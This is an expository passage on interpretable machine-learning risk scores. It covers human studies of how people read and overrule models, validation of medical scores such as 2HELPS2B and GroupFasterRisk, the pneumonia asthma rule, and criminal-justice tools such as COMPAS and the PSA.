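Many of the gaps in AUC between good risk scores and black-box models are between 0.01 and 0.03, which is hard to picture. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients will develop a complication, and staff can check 1,000 patients, so each model flags the 1,000 it ranks highest. If a model's scores for patients with and without the complication follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC determines how many of the 500 it flags.

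| Model | AUC | Complications found | Complications missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.83 | 239 | 261 |
| Additive model | 0.82 | 229 | 271 |
| Short risk score | 0.80 | 211 | 289 |

Losing 0.01 in AUC means missing about 10 more cases, and losing 0.03 means missing about 28 more. The hospital could avoid the extra misses by checking more patients. To find 239 complications, it would need about 1,080 alarms with the additive model and 1,250 with the short score. Whether transparency is worth 250 more checks depends on what a check costs and whether early treatment works.

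Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, and a model can do better or worse near the top of its ranking than its AUC implies, as with the Seattle houses. The hospital should also confirm that the difference is real before paying for extra checks. With 500 complications among 10,000 patients, the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.012. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a difference of 0.01 could still be due to chance.

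## Testing whether people can read and use the model

Giving up some accuracy for a readable model makes sense only if people can do something with it that they could not do with a black box. Calling a model "interpretable" may mean that people can do any of four things with it, and researchers test each one differently.

| Ability | Typical test |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Show people the model and a new case, and ask what the model will predict |
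| Spotting its errors | Include cases that the model gets badly wrong, and see who notices |
| Knowing when to overrule it | Compare how often people depart from right and wrong predictions |
| Making better decisions | Compare people's final answers with the truth, with and without the model |

Someone can have the first ability without the others. Anyone who can add can work out a CHADS2 score, but the total doesn't show which patients' stroke risk the score overestimates or underestimates.

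Overruling a model well is hard. Suppose a model is right about 80 patients in 100, and a doctor overrules it for 10 of the 20 it gets wrong and 10 of the 80 it gets right. She is four times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a right one, but her decisions are no more accurate than the model's.

### Predicting the output

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of unordered rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

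| Change to the rules | Extra time per correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | about 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, possibly chance |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use, such as "frail" for "over 80 or living in a care home". People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when they used a name for it, perhaps because they didn't have to look up a definition.

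None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably slowed them down instead. The kind of question mattered more. A rejected loan applicant is likely to ask whether changing a fact would change the answer, and participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out this kind of question than to predict the output. They also made more mistakes.

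The form of a model matters as well as its size. In 2011 Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules for credit scoring. According to a summary by Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports that larger models also led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, though the link with size was weaker in parts of the experiment. It adds that Huysmans's team did not report whether participants knew anything about credit.

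### Catching errors and overruling the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested all four abilities in experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some used a two-variable model, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others used an eight-variable model. Some saw the formula, and others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

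In the first experiment, people who saw the two-variable formula were best at predicting their model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-variable black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because people with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model alone.

The experiment also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its estimate much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

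In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction. Someone who first guessed $800,000, saw a prediction of $1 million and settled on $900,000 had moved halfway. People moved about as far with the clear two-variable model as with the eight-variable black box. This time, seeing the formula did not make them significantly worse at correcting errors.

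Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the model's error less than those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant among those who were warned, although a small gap remained for one of the two unusual apartments.

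The participants were members of the public using an unfamiliar formula, and they received a flat fee. Doctors who have used a score for years may behave differently, and so may people reading a rule list instead of a linear formula. Still, the results count against the assumption that showing people how a model works will by itself help them notice its mistakes.

The researchers, however, found the model's weakness by reading it. They saw how much it added for each bathroom and chose the odd apartments accordingly, which would have been harder with a black box. Transparency may therefore help people who examine a model before it is used more than people who use it to decide cases. For the second group, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate before showing the prediction, flagging unusual cases, and hiding the formula until users ask for it.

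Using fewer variables may not help people judge a model's quality. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports no evidence that the number of variables affected how well people identified the more accurate model.

### What people prefer

People may understand a short rule and still not believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed 258 people pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. In one pair, the first rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its gills, stalk, ring and spores, and the second used only its smell. The rules in most pairs were similarly accurate, but the participants did not know this.

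People tended to find longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms or the quality of life in cities. The rank correlation between length and plausibility was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

Familiarity with the subject may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment with 100 students. The students found larger models easier to understand when the topic was employment, which they were expected to know about, but harder when it was contact lenses. In 1993, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

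Preferences also differ between professions. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 14 people from finance and 20 AI researchers four versions of the same fraud and loan models. The finance group chose a plain sentence, such as "predict default when total payment is low", in 57% of assessments and a points-based version in 29%. The AI researchers chose the points-based version in 72% and the sentence in 18%. Participants didn't see how accurate each version was, so their choices don't show which one they would use in practice.

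People's preference for a model is also weak evidence that they will make better decisions with it. Participants in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities or counterfactuals. The paper states that this does not establish better understanding, appropriate reliance or better clinical performance. To test whether a tree improves decisions, a hospital would have to compare decisions made with and without it, much as field studies in courts compare judges' decisions with and without a risk score.

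### Counting as a measure of readability

The usual argument for keeping a model to about seven items comes from George Miller's 1956 paper on short-term memory. But Miller's items were chunks, which can each hold several pieces of information. Lage and colleagues give the example of CIAFBINSA, nine letters that are easy to remember as three chunks, CIA, FBI and NSA. The number of chunks in a model therefore depends on what its reader already knows.

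Miller's limit also concerns what people hold in memory, and someone with a printed rule list can reread it. Participants in Lage and colleagues' study read up to ten lines without a measurable loss of accuracy. The limit is more relevant to a score that doctors must remember at the bedside, such as CHADS2.

Counting lines is also an imperfect way to measure how hard a rule list is to read, because some additions slow readers more than others. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, one new concept added about as much reading time as five or six new lines. A developer who shortened a rule list by defining new terms could therefore make it slower to read.

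Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, propose a broader measure, the Rule Understandability Score:

score = (S + (1 − N) + (1 − C)) / 3.

S is the overlap between the rules a method finds in repeated runs. N is the number of rules, and C is the average number of conditions per rule. The formula rescales N and C so that the lowest value in the comparison becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

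On American election data, a random forest scored 0.489 on this measure and a single decision tree scored 0.251, although most people would rather read the tree. The forest's rules had only about two conditions each, which partly made up for how many there were.

Suppose a tree has 12 rules with four conditions each, a forest has 3,000 rules with two conditions each, and both are equally stable. If only these two models are compared, they get the same score, because the tree has fewer rules and the forest has fewer conditions per rule. Adding a third model with 20 rules of ten conditions each would raise the tree's score by 0.25, even though the tree stays the same.

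Murali Krishnan and Hougen gave the three parts equal weight instead of estimating the weights from how well people read the models. Their tests compare algorithms, so a high score is not evidence that anyone understood the rules. They also propose a second score that includes predictive performance, so a model can be rated more interpretable just because it predicts better. Counts and formulas like these are useful for comparing two versions of the same kind of model, but a developer still has to test the model with its intended readers.

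### What "otherwise" hides

Each rule in a list applies only to people whom the earlier rules did not capture. Consider this made-up list for predicting a patient's risk:

1. If the patient is on dialysis, predict high risk.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is under 50, predict low risk.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has had a stroke, predict high risk.
4. Otherwise, if blood pressure is normal, predict low risk.
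5. Otherwise, if the patient smokes, predict high risk.
6. Otherwise, predict low risk.

The last line is the default, so the list has five rules. Rule 5 applies only to smokers aged 50 or over with abnormal blood pressure, no earlier stroke and no dialysis. Someone who reads it by itself may think the list predicts high risk for every smoker, but a 45-year-old smoker who is not on dialysis gets a low-risk prediction from rule 2.

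Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) measured this kind of mistake in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a rule list and a decision tree, each approximating a black-box model that predicted diabetes. One question depended on seeing that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients on arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly. For the matching question about the tree, 91% answered correctly, although the tree was much larger. The tree came from the researchers' own method, and the two questions were not identical, so the difference may not be entirely due to the word "otherwise".

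*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment in which people read unordered rules faster and more accurately than rule lists. But when rules are unordered, two with opposite predictions may apply to the same person, or none may apply, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet*.

A list is safer to read piece by piece if all its rules predict the same outcome and only the default differs, as in the Broward list. Software can also show only the part of a model that is relevant to a question. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) reports a study with 33 participants in which this cut the time people took to answer almost in half.

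Even a careful reader may give more reasons for a prediction than necessary. Suppose a 60-year-old smoker with high blood pressure reaches rule 5, which predicts high risk. The full path to this rule contains five reasons: no dialysis, age, no stroke, blood pressure and smoking. The list would still have predicted high risk if the patient had been on dialysis or had had a stroke, so only age, blood pressure and smoking are needed to explain the prediction.

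Marques-Silva and Ignatiev define a good explanation as a set of facts that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any fact were removed. They found that the reasons people would read off trees and rule lists often fail this test, and they conclude that even interpretable models need a program to explain them. That conclusion seems too strong for a three-rule list. An explanation with two unnecessary facts is still true, and for many purposes the extra facts do little harm. The problem grows with longer lists, which difficult data tend to require.

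### Misreading "and", percentages and points

Some readers misunderstand "and" in a rule. "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who is either, but a rule that says "diabetes and hypertension" covers only patients with both. Fürnkranz and colleagues added screening questions in which one rule contained conditions that could not both be true. The share of people who failed the screening quiz rose from 11% to 31% for rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for rules about mushrooms. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

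People also pay too little attention to how many cases support a rule. When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants this number along with each rule's accuracy, participants found more accurate rules more plausible, but not rules supported by more cases. One rule about bad films was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and another for 29 of 55, or 53%. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for the first and 6.7 for the second, so the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. A rule list that prints a percentage beside each rule should also print the number of cases.

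The most serious mistake in reading a risk score is to treat points as causes, which London warned about. FasterRisk's income score gives four points for being married, but this doesn't mean that getting married would raise someone's income. An item's points also depend on what else is in the score. The eight-variable apartment model subtracted money for each additional room because it counted bedrooms separately. Lumadjeng and colleagues' loan rule counts a high income towards a prediction of default. When asked how a condition changed the prediction, their respondents answered correctly at least 92% of the time, but the question did not test whether they understood why.

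Expert readers can sometimes catch such patterns. The tree from Bastani and colleagues predicted a low risk of diabetes for some patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The data fitted this explanation, since similar patients with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with an earlier visit. Someone who accepted the low prediction without looking for the reason behind it might have withdrawn preventive care from patients who still needed it.

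Even the questions in that study encouraged participants to interpret the tree causally. In one, participants were asked which patients a hospital should help to stop smoking if it wanted to reduce diabetes, "according to the decision tree". The tree can show whose predicted risk would change if the entry for smoking changed, but the hospital would need evidence about the effects of quitting to find out whose diabetes it would prevent.

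## Checking a score for use in medicine

Risk scores were common in hospitals long before machine learning was. Ustun and Rudin attribute this to the fact that a doctor at the bedside can add up the points without a calculator, see how the risk would change if two items changed together, and overrule the result for an unusual patient. Because a score gives a risk for every total, each hospital can choose its own cut-off after the score has been developed. A hospital with few spare beds might act at four points and another at three.

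A score is also more useful if it needs few measurements. APACHE IV, a standard score for the risk of death in intensive care, uses 142 variables. Zhu and colleagues note that a score this long is more prone to error and that hospitals may not have every variable for every patient. They could not calculate APACHE for one of their two data sets because the reason for admission was too hard to recover from the records.

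These advantages explain why doctors adopt a score, but an inaccurate score is just as easy to add up. Doctors can easily overrule a score, but the apartment-price experiments suggest that seeing how a model works does not by itself help people overrule it well.

### What to check before use

Doctors act on the risk printed beside a patient's total score, so a hospital needs to know whether that risk is right for its own patients. This check of calibration takes a lot of data, because among 100 patients with a true risk of 5%, anywhere from one to ten may fall ill by chance.

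External validation tests the finished score on patients from another place or time. It can reveal faults that cross-validation misses, because cross-validation draws its test cases from the same hospitals as its training cases, where patients are measured and treated in the same ways. For example, the 5.9% risk that CHADS2 assigns to three points was much too high for a later group of patients.

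A score can also be correct on average but wrong for every group of patients. Suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of men and women, and the score predicts a 10% risk for all of them. If the true risk is 5% for men and 15% for women, the average prediction still matches the overall rate. The hospital therefore has to repeat the checks for each group with enough patients to give a reliable result.

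The hardest thing to check is whether the score improves decisions. If doctors already treat everyone the score would flag, even a very accurate score makes no difference. Past records can't show this, so someone has to compare what happens with and without the score.

### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and colleagues described it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another model, a set of rules learned from the data, included a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

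The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld the care that made these patients low-risk.

The team could have deleted the rule, but it was more worried that the neural network might have learned the asthma pattern too, along with others that nobody had noticed. For example, Caruana and colleagues explain that if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team decided the network was too dangerous to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

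Most of the usual checks would have missed the problem. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 15% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for them will pass a calibration check, even one limited to asthma patients. It will also pass external validation at any hospital that treats asthma patients the same way. But if doctors send 100 of these patients home because of the prediction, about 15 will die instead of 5.

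The case shows that a model can predict accurately and still be a dangerous guide to treatment, and that reading the model can reveal this before anyone is hurt. Readable models can still make such mistakes, as the rule learner did. People caught this one because it contradicted something every doctor knows, but they might have missed a similar rule about an unfamiliar blood test.

The team could have examined the network by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in its inputs and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. This only works for patterns that someone thinks to test, which is why the team worried about the ones it had not thought of.

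The team gave up 0.09 in AUC, far more than most losses in recent comparisons, and might not have needed to. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model that included some pairs of variables to one of the project's data sets. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but doctors could see that term and change it.

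### The stroke rule list

In 2015, Letham, Rudin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to replace a bedside score with a rule list. They fitted a Bayesian rule list to insurance records of 12,586 Americans with atrial fibrillation, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year. The first rule gave patients over 60 with paralysis on one side a stroke risk of 58.9%. The second gave remaining patients with disease of the brain's blood vessels a risk of 47.8%.

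The list's AUC was 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS2 and 0.677 for CHA2DS2-VASc. But the comparison favored the list, because its developers trained it on part of the same database and could choose from more than 4,000 diagnoses and drugs, while both older scores were developed on other patients. Testing all three on a third set of patients would have been fairer. The 2024 European guidelines still recommend a score derived from CHADS2.

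### Intensive-care scores in Boston and elsewhere

Zhu and colleagues tested their scores on patients from hospitals that were not in the training data. They trained GroupFasterRisk on MIMIC-III, which holds records from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. After exclusions, they had 30,238 patients. They tested the finished scores on about 109,000 patients in eICU, a database of records from many American hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

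The older scores in the comparison also use measurements from the first day to estimate the risk of dying in hospital. SAPS II dates from 1993. OASIS, from 2013, is an early machine-learned score. Its developers picked the variables with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best selections over many rounds. APACHE IVa is a version of APACHE IV.

| Score | Variables | AUC on MIMIC-III | AUC on eICU |
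|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not calculated | 0.873 |

Every score did better on eICU than in Boston, although new models usually do worse on outside data. The older scores improved too, so the eICU patients were probably just easier to rank. The gaps between scores are therefore more informative than the improvement in each score. The ten-variable score kept its whole lead over OASIS. The 15-variable score's lead over SAPS II shrank from 0.041 to 0.015, so much of that lead had come from training and testing in the same hospital.

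Extra variables also helped less outside Boston. Going from 15 variables to 40 added 0.022 in Boston but only 0.005 on eICU, a small gain for 25 more measurements. The 40-variable score has 80 coefficients on eICU, so few nurses would want to add it up by hand. The score came within 0.009 of APACHE IVa in AUC and was slightly ahead on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.495 against 0.489). Zhu and colleagues had left out patients for whom eICU held no APACHE prediction, which if anything helped APACHE.

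In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of GroupFasterRisk with other machine-learning methods, random forests ranked patients best, as measured by AUC. They used about a million parameters, while GroupFasterRisk used at most 82. The abstract describes the risk scores as "on par with black box ML models", but the main text doesn't give the size of the forests' lead, so readers have to estimate it from a chart. A hospital would want the figure, because even a difference of 0.01 can matter. In the earlier example of a hospital with 500 complications, losing 0.01 in AUC meant missing about ten more of them.

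#### Calibration and subgroups

Zhu and colleagues also compared actual with predicted deaths. Among men in eICU, there were 52 deaths for every 100 that SAPS II predicted, 82 for every 100 from APACHE IVa and 94 for every 100 from OASIS. The ten-variable GroupFasterRisk score came closest, with 103. But the researchers had first recalibrated their own scores on 2,000 eICU patients, and they describe no such step for the older ones. SAPS II might have done much better after the same recalibration. A hospital should therefore refit the risk table of any old score before using it, and a couple of thousand past patients may be enough.

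Results by ethnic group were broadly reassuring. The 15-variable score had an AUC of 0.846 for African American patients, 0.854 for white patients and 0.873 for Hispanic patients. However, SAPS II also reached 0.846 for African American patients, so the new score had no advantage in AUC in that group. The highest figure, 0.895, was for Native American patients, but there were only about 740 of them.

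The sepsis results are the best argument for external validation, because a hospital that had seen only the cross-validation would have picked the wrong score. Zhu and colleagues trained separate scores on Boston patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In cross-validation, a 17-variable version beat OASIS by 0.068. But on eICU patients with sepsis, the versions with 10, 15 and 40 variables reached 0.684, 0.720 and 0.696, all worse than OASIS at 0.734. Scores trained on all the Boston patients reached 0.776, 0.783 and 0.794 on the same eICU patients. Zhu and colleagues attribute the sepsis scores' poor results to their small training set of about 3,500 patients.

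Reading the scores revealed a fault similar to the asthma rule. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures consciousness, with 3 as its lowest value. A version without monotonicity constraints gave patients at 3 a lower risk than patients at 6. Zhu and colleagues accept that this reflected the training data, perhaps because some of the patients at 3 were only sedated. They required the predicted risk never to fall as consciousness worsened, and constrained three other variables in the same way. With these constraints, the AUC on eICU rose by 0.001 to 0.004.

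The study used only past records, so it can't show whether doctors would make better decisions with the scores. The newest records are from 2015, and all the patients were in American hospitals.

### 2HELPS2B, a score for seizures

Many seizures in critically ill patients cause no visible convulsions. Doctors can find them only with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous EEG can run for days and needs machines, technicians and specialists, so hospitals want to know which patients can safely stop monitoring early.

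Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build a score for this purpose. They had 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients at three American hospitals, with 24 candidate variables. They allowed the program at most six items and whole-number points from −10 to 10. It produced 2HELPS2B, whose name is a mnemonic for its items:

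| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Bursts of rhythmic activity lasting less than 10 seconds | 2 |
| Repeating discharges on one side, or on both sides independently, or slow rhythmic waves on one side | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |

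A patient with a brain haemorrhage whose arm has been twitching, and whose EEG shows repeating discharges on one side, scores two points. Adding the points is easy, but a specialist has to read the EEG first, because five of the six items describe patterns in it.

In cross-validation, the score had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7%. An ordinary regression with 21 variables and unrounded coefficients did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%, a difference of 0.018 in AUC. These figures may be slightly too good, because Struck and colleagues split the recordings at random. Some patients had more than one recording, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data.

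#### Testing the score elsewhere

In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (2020), Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres, one of them in Brussels. Several of these researchers had helped to develop the score.

| Total points | Predicted risk | Observed in 2017 | Observed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
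| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |

The agreement is impressive, especially because seizures were more common in the new group, at 22% of patients compared with 13% of the original recordings. The AUC was 0.804. The calibration error was 4.0%, below the researchers' target of 5%, though its confidence interval reached 6.2%.

The score underestimated the risk for patients with a total of two points, by the same amount both times. Adjusting the table within RiskSLIM could not have prevented this, because each point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A hospital can correct the printed table by changing the risk for that total from 27% to 34%.

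In this first analysis, the researchers calculated the score from the whole recording, so some of the patterns they counted may have appeared after the seizure the score was supposed to predict. A second analysis, closer to how doctors would use the score, used only the first hour of EEG and left out anyone who had a seizure in that hour.

| Score after one hour | Patients | Seizure risk over 72 hours | Suggested monitoring | Risk of missing a seizure by stopping then |
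|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 597 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 310 | 26.6% | at least 24 hours | 3.1% |

If a hospital monitored 1,000 patients with no points for only an hour, it would miss seizures in about 31 of them. The researchers consider that acceptable. A doctor who wants the risk below 2% would need to monitor these patients for 3.3 hours, and those with one point for 29 hours. The advice is less certain for the high-risk group, where the remaining risk could be anywhere from 0.3% to 8.6%. It also doesn't cover patients who have an EEG after cardiac arrest to predict their recovery, since the study excluded them.

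Other researchers have since tested the score on different patients and shorter recordings. Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues tested it on people with head injuries and bleeding in or around the brain (*Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, 2020). Hsiao, Chang and colleagues applied it to 670 routine EEGs from a hospital in Taiwan, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long (*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, 2025). The AUC for seizures within the next 24 hours was 0.881, higher than in either earlier study.

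That figure needs some caution because an earlier seizure is an item in the score, and 79 of the 86 recordings followed by a seizure came from patients who had already had one. Seizure history alone would have given an AUC of about 0.77, so the EEG items added some predictive value. The hospital had no continuous EEG, and most of the seizures it recorded were convulsive. No patient with zero points had a recorded seizure within 24 hours, but some may have had silent ones.

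In *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026) followed 33 patients in Ecuador who remained unconscious after doctors stopped sedation. Four of the nine patients with two or more points showed no improvement, compared with one of the other 24. Five such patients are too few to be evidence that the score predicts recovery, but the result is a reason for a larger study. The study did not test whether the score predicts seizures.

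#### Whether the score changed monitoring

The best evidence that 2HELPS2B changes what doctors do comes from the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, which added the score and its suggested monitoring time to EEG reports in January 2025. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares the next four months with the two months before, counting only patients who scored two points or fewer and had no seizures during monitoring.

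| Score | Average hours before | Average hours after | Suggested hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Monitoring became shorter at every score, but patients with no points were still monitored for over 16 hours, when one hour should have been enough. Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5% reduction, which matches the fall from December, the month with the longest average, to February, the month with the shortest. Averaged over all the patients in the table, the time fell from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, or 15%. But scores were higher in the second period, and with the same mix of scores in both periods, the time would have fallen by about 20%.

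The study had no control group, and the hospital also gave its specialists lectures and reminders that might have shortened monitoring on their own. In VJNeurology's *The 2HELPS2B score* (2025), a neurologist at the University of North Carolina also describes fewer hours of monitoring for low-risk patients, but an interview is weaker evidence than even a small study.

The safety results from Galveston are encouraging but odd. All 18 patients with detected seizures after the change had scored above two in the first hour, so the score missed none of them. But at the predicted rate of 27%, about ten of the 38 patients with exactly two points should have had a seizure, and none did. Either these patients differed from those in the earlier studies or the staff scored them differently. Valaparla and colleagues also call two points low risk, while the 2020 validation puts them in the high-risk group.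 A hospital that copies the scheme needs to decide whether to treat two points as low or high risk.

It is also unclear how much patients benefit from the monitoring that the score helps to ration. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* (Sharma, Nunes and Alkhachroum, 2022) describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG found more seizures, but about the same number of patients in each group had died after six months. A trial of that size could miss a modest difference in deaths, and Sharma and colleagues do not think hospitals that have continuous EEG should abandon it.

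## Checking a score for use in courts

A court can check a risk score in the same ways a hospital can, but the outcome is harder to measure because courts have records of arrests and convictions, which are not the same as crimes. American courts use both secret and published scores, so researchers have compared the two.

### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (Räz, 2022) describes how COMPAS works and compares it with a Swiss tool. COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It produces one score for the risk of any new offence and another for the risk of violence, each from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The company behind COMPAS has said that the score for any new offence comes from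 a linear regression trained on data from 2002, but it keeps the details secret.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a published tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use when deciding whether to release people before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. The PSA uses age and eight facts about a defendant's charges and history. It has a score from 1 to 6 for new criminal activity, another for missing a court date, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, list the points for new criminal activity:

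| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Any earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Any earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Any earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

A second table converts the total, which can reach 13, into the score from 1 to 6. A 22-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date has 7 points, which gives a score of 5. If he had been arrested after his 23rd birthday, he would have had 5 points and a score of 4.

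Each jurisdiction then uses its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation about release, bail and supervision. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant the same score but different recommendations, so anyone checking a recommendation needs the local rules as well as the points.

### Loomis and Rodriguez

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge cited his COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because he could not examine how the tool produced them.

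The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016. It held that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that contain the scores to include a warning to judges about the tool's secrecy and other limitations. The court noted that Loomis could check whether the answers on his form were correct. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

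The case of Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York State, shows why checking the answers may not be enough. A parole board turned him down in 2016 after he received a high COMPAS score, despite his excellent record of rehabilitation. He found a wrong answer on his form but could not show the board that it mattered, because he could not find out how much it had raised his score. Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, blame uncritical reliance on COMPAS for wrongful refusals of parole at his prison.

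If Rodriguez had been scored with a published formula, like the PSA's, he could have shown the board how much the wrong answer changed his score. He would still have needed someone with the authority to correct the form.

### Simple models and lay people in Broward County

COMPAS was about as accurate as simple published models on the Broward data, which makes its secrecy harder to defend. Angelino and colleagues compared it with short rule lists from CORELS. The lists were right for an average of 66.5% of test cases and COMPAS for 66.0%, a difference of about five people in 1,000.

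In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. They also recruited 400 people online, showed them short descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to predict whether each would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Each description contained only five facts, all of them useful, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. About half the defendants were arrested again, so people did not have to judge how rare the outcome was. A judge gets a much messier file and may never learn what happened to the defendant.

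Lin and colleagues recruited 645 people to judge 50 cases each. Under conditions like the original ones, people were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%. The gap between people and the two algorithms widened when the task was to predict arrests for violence. Only 11% of the defendants had such an arrest. COMPAS and the regression were each right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

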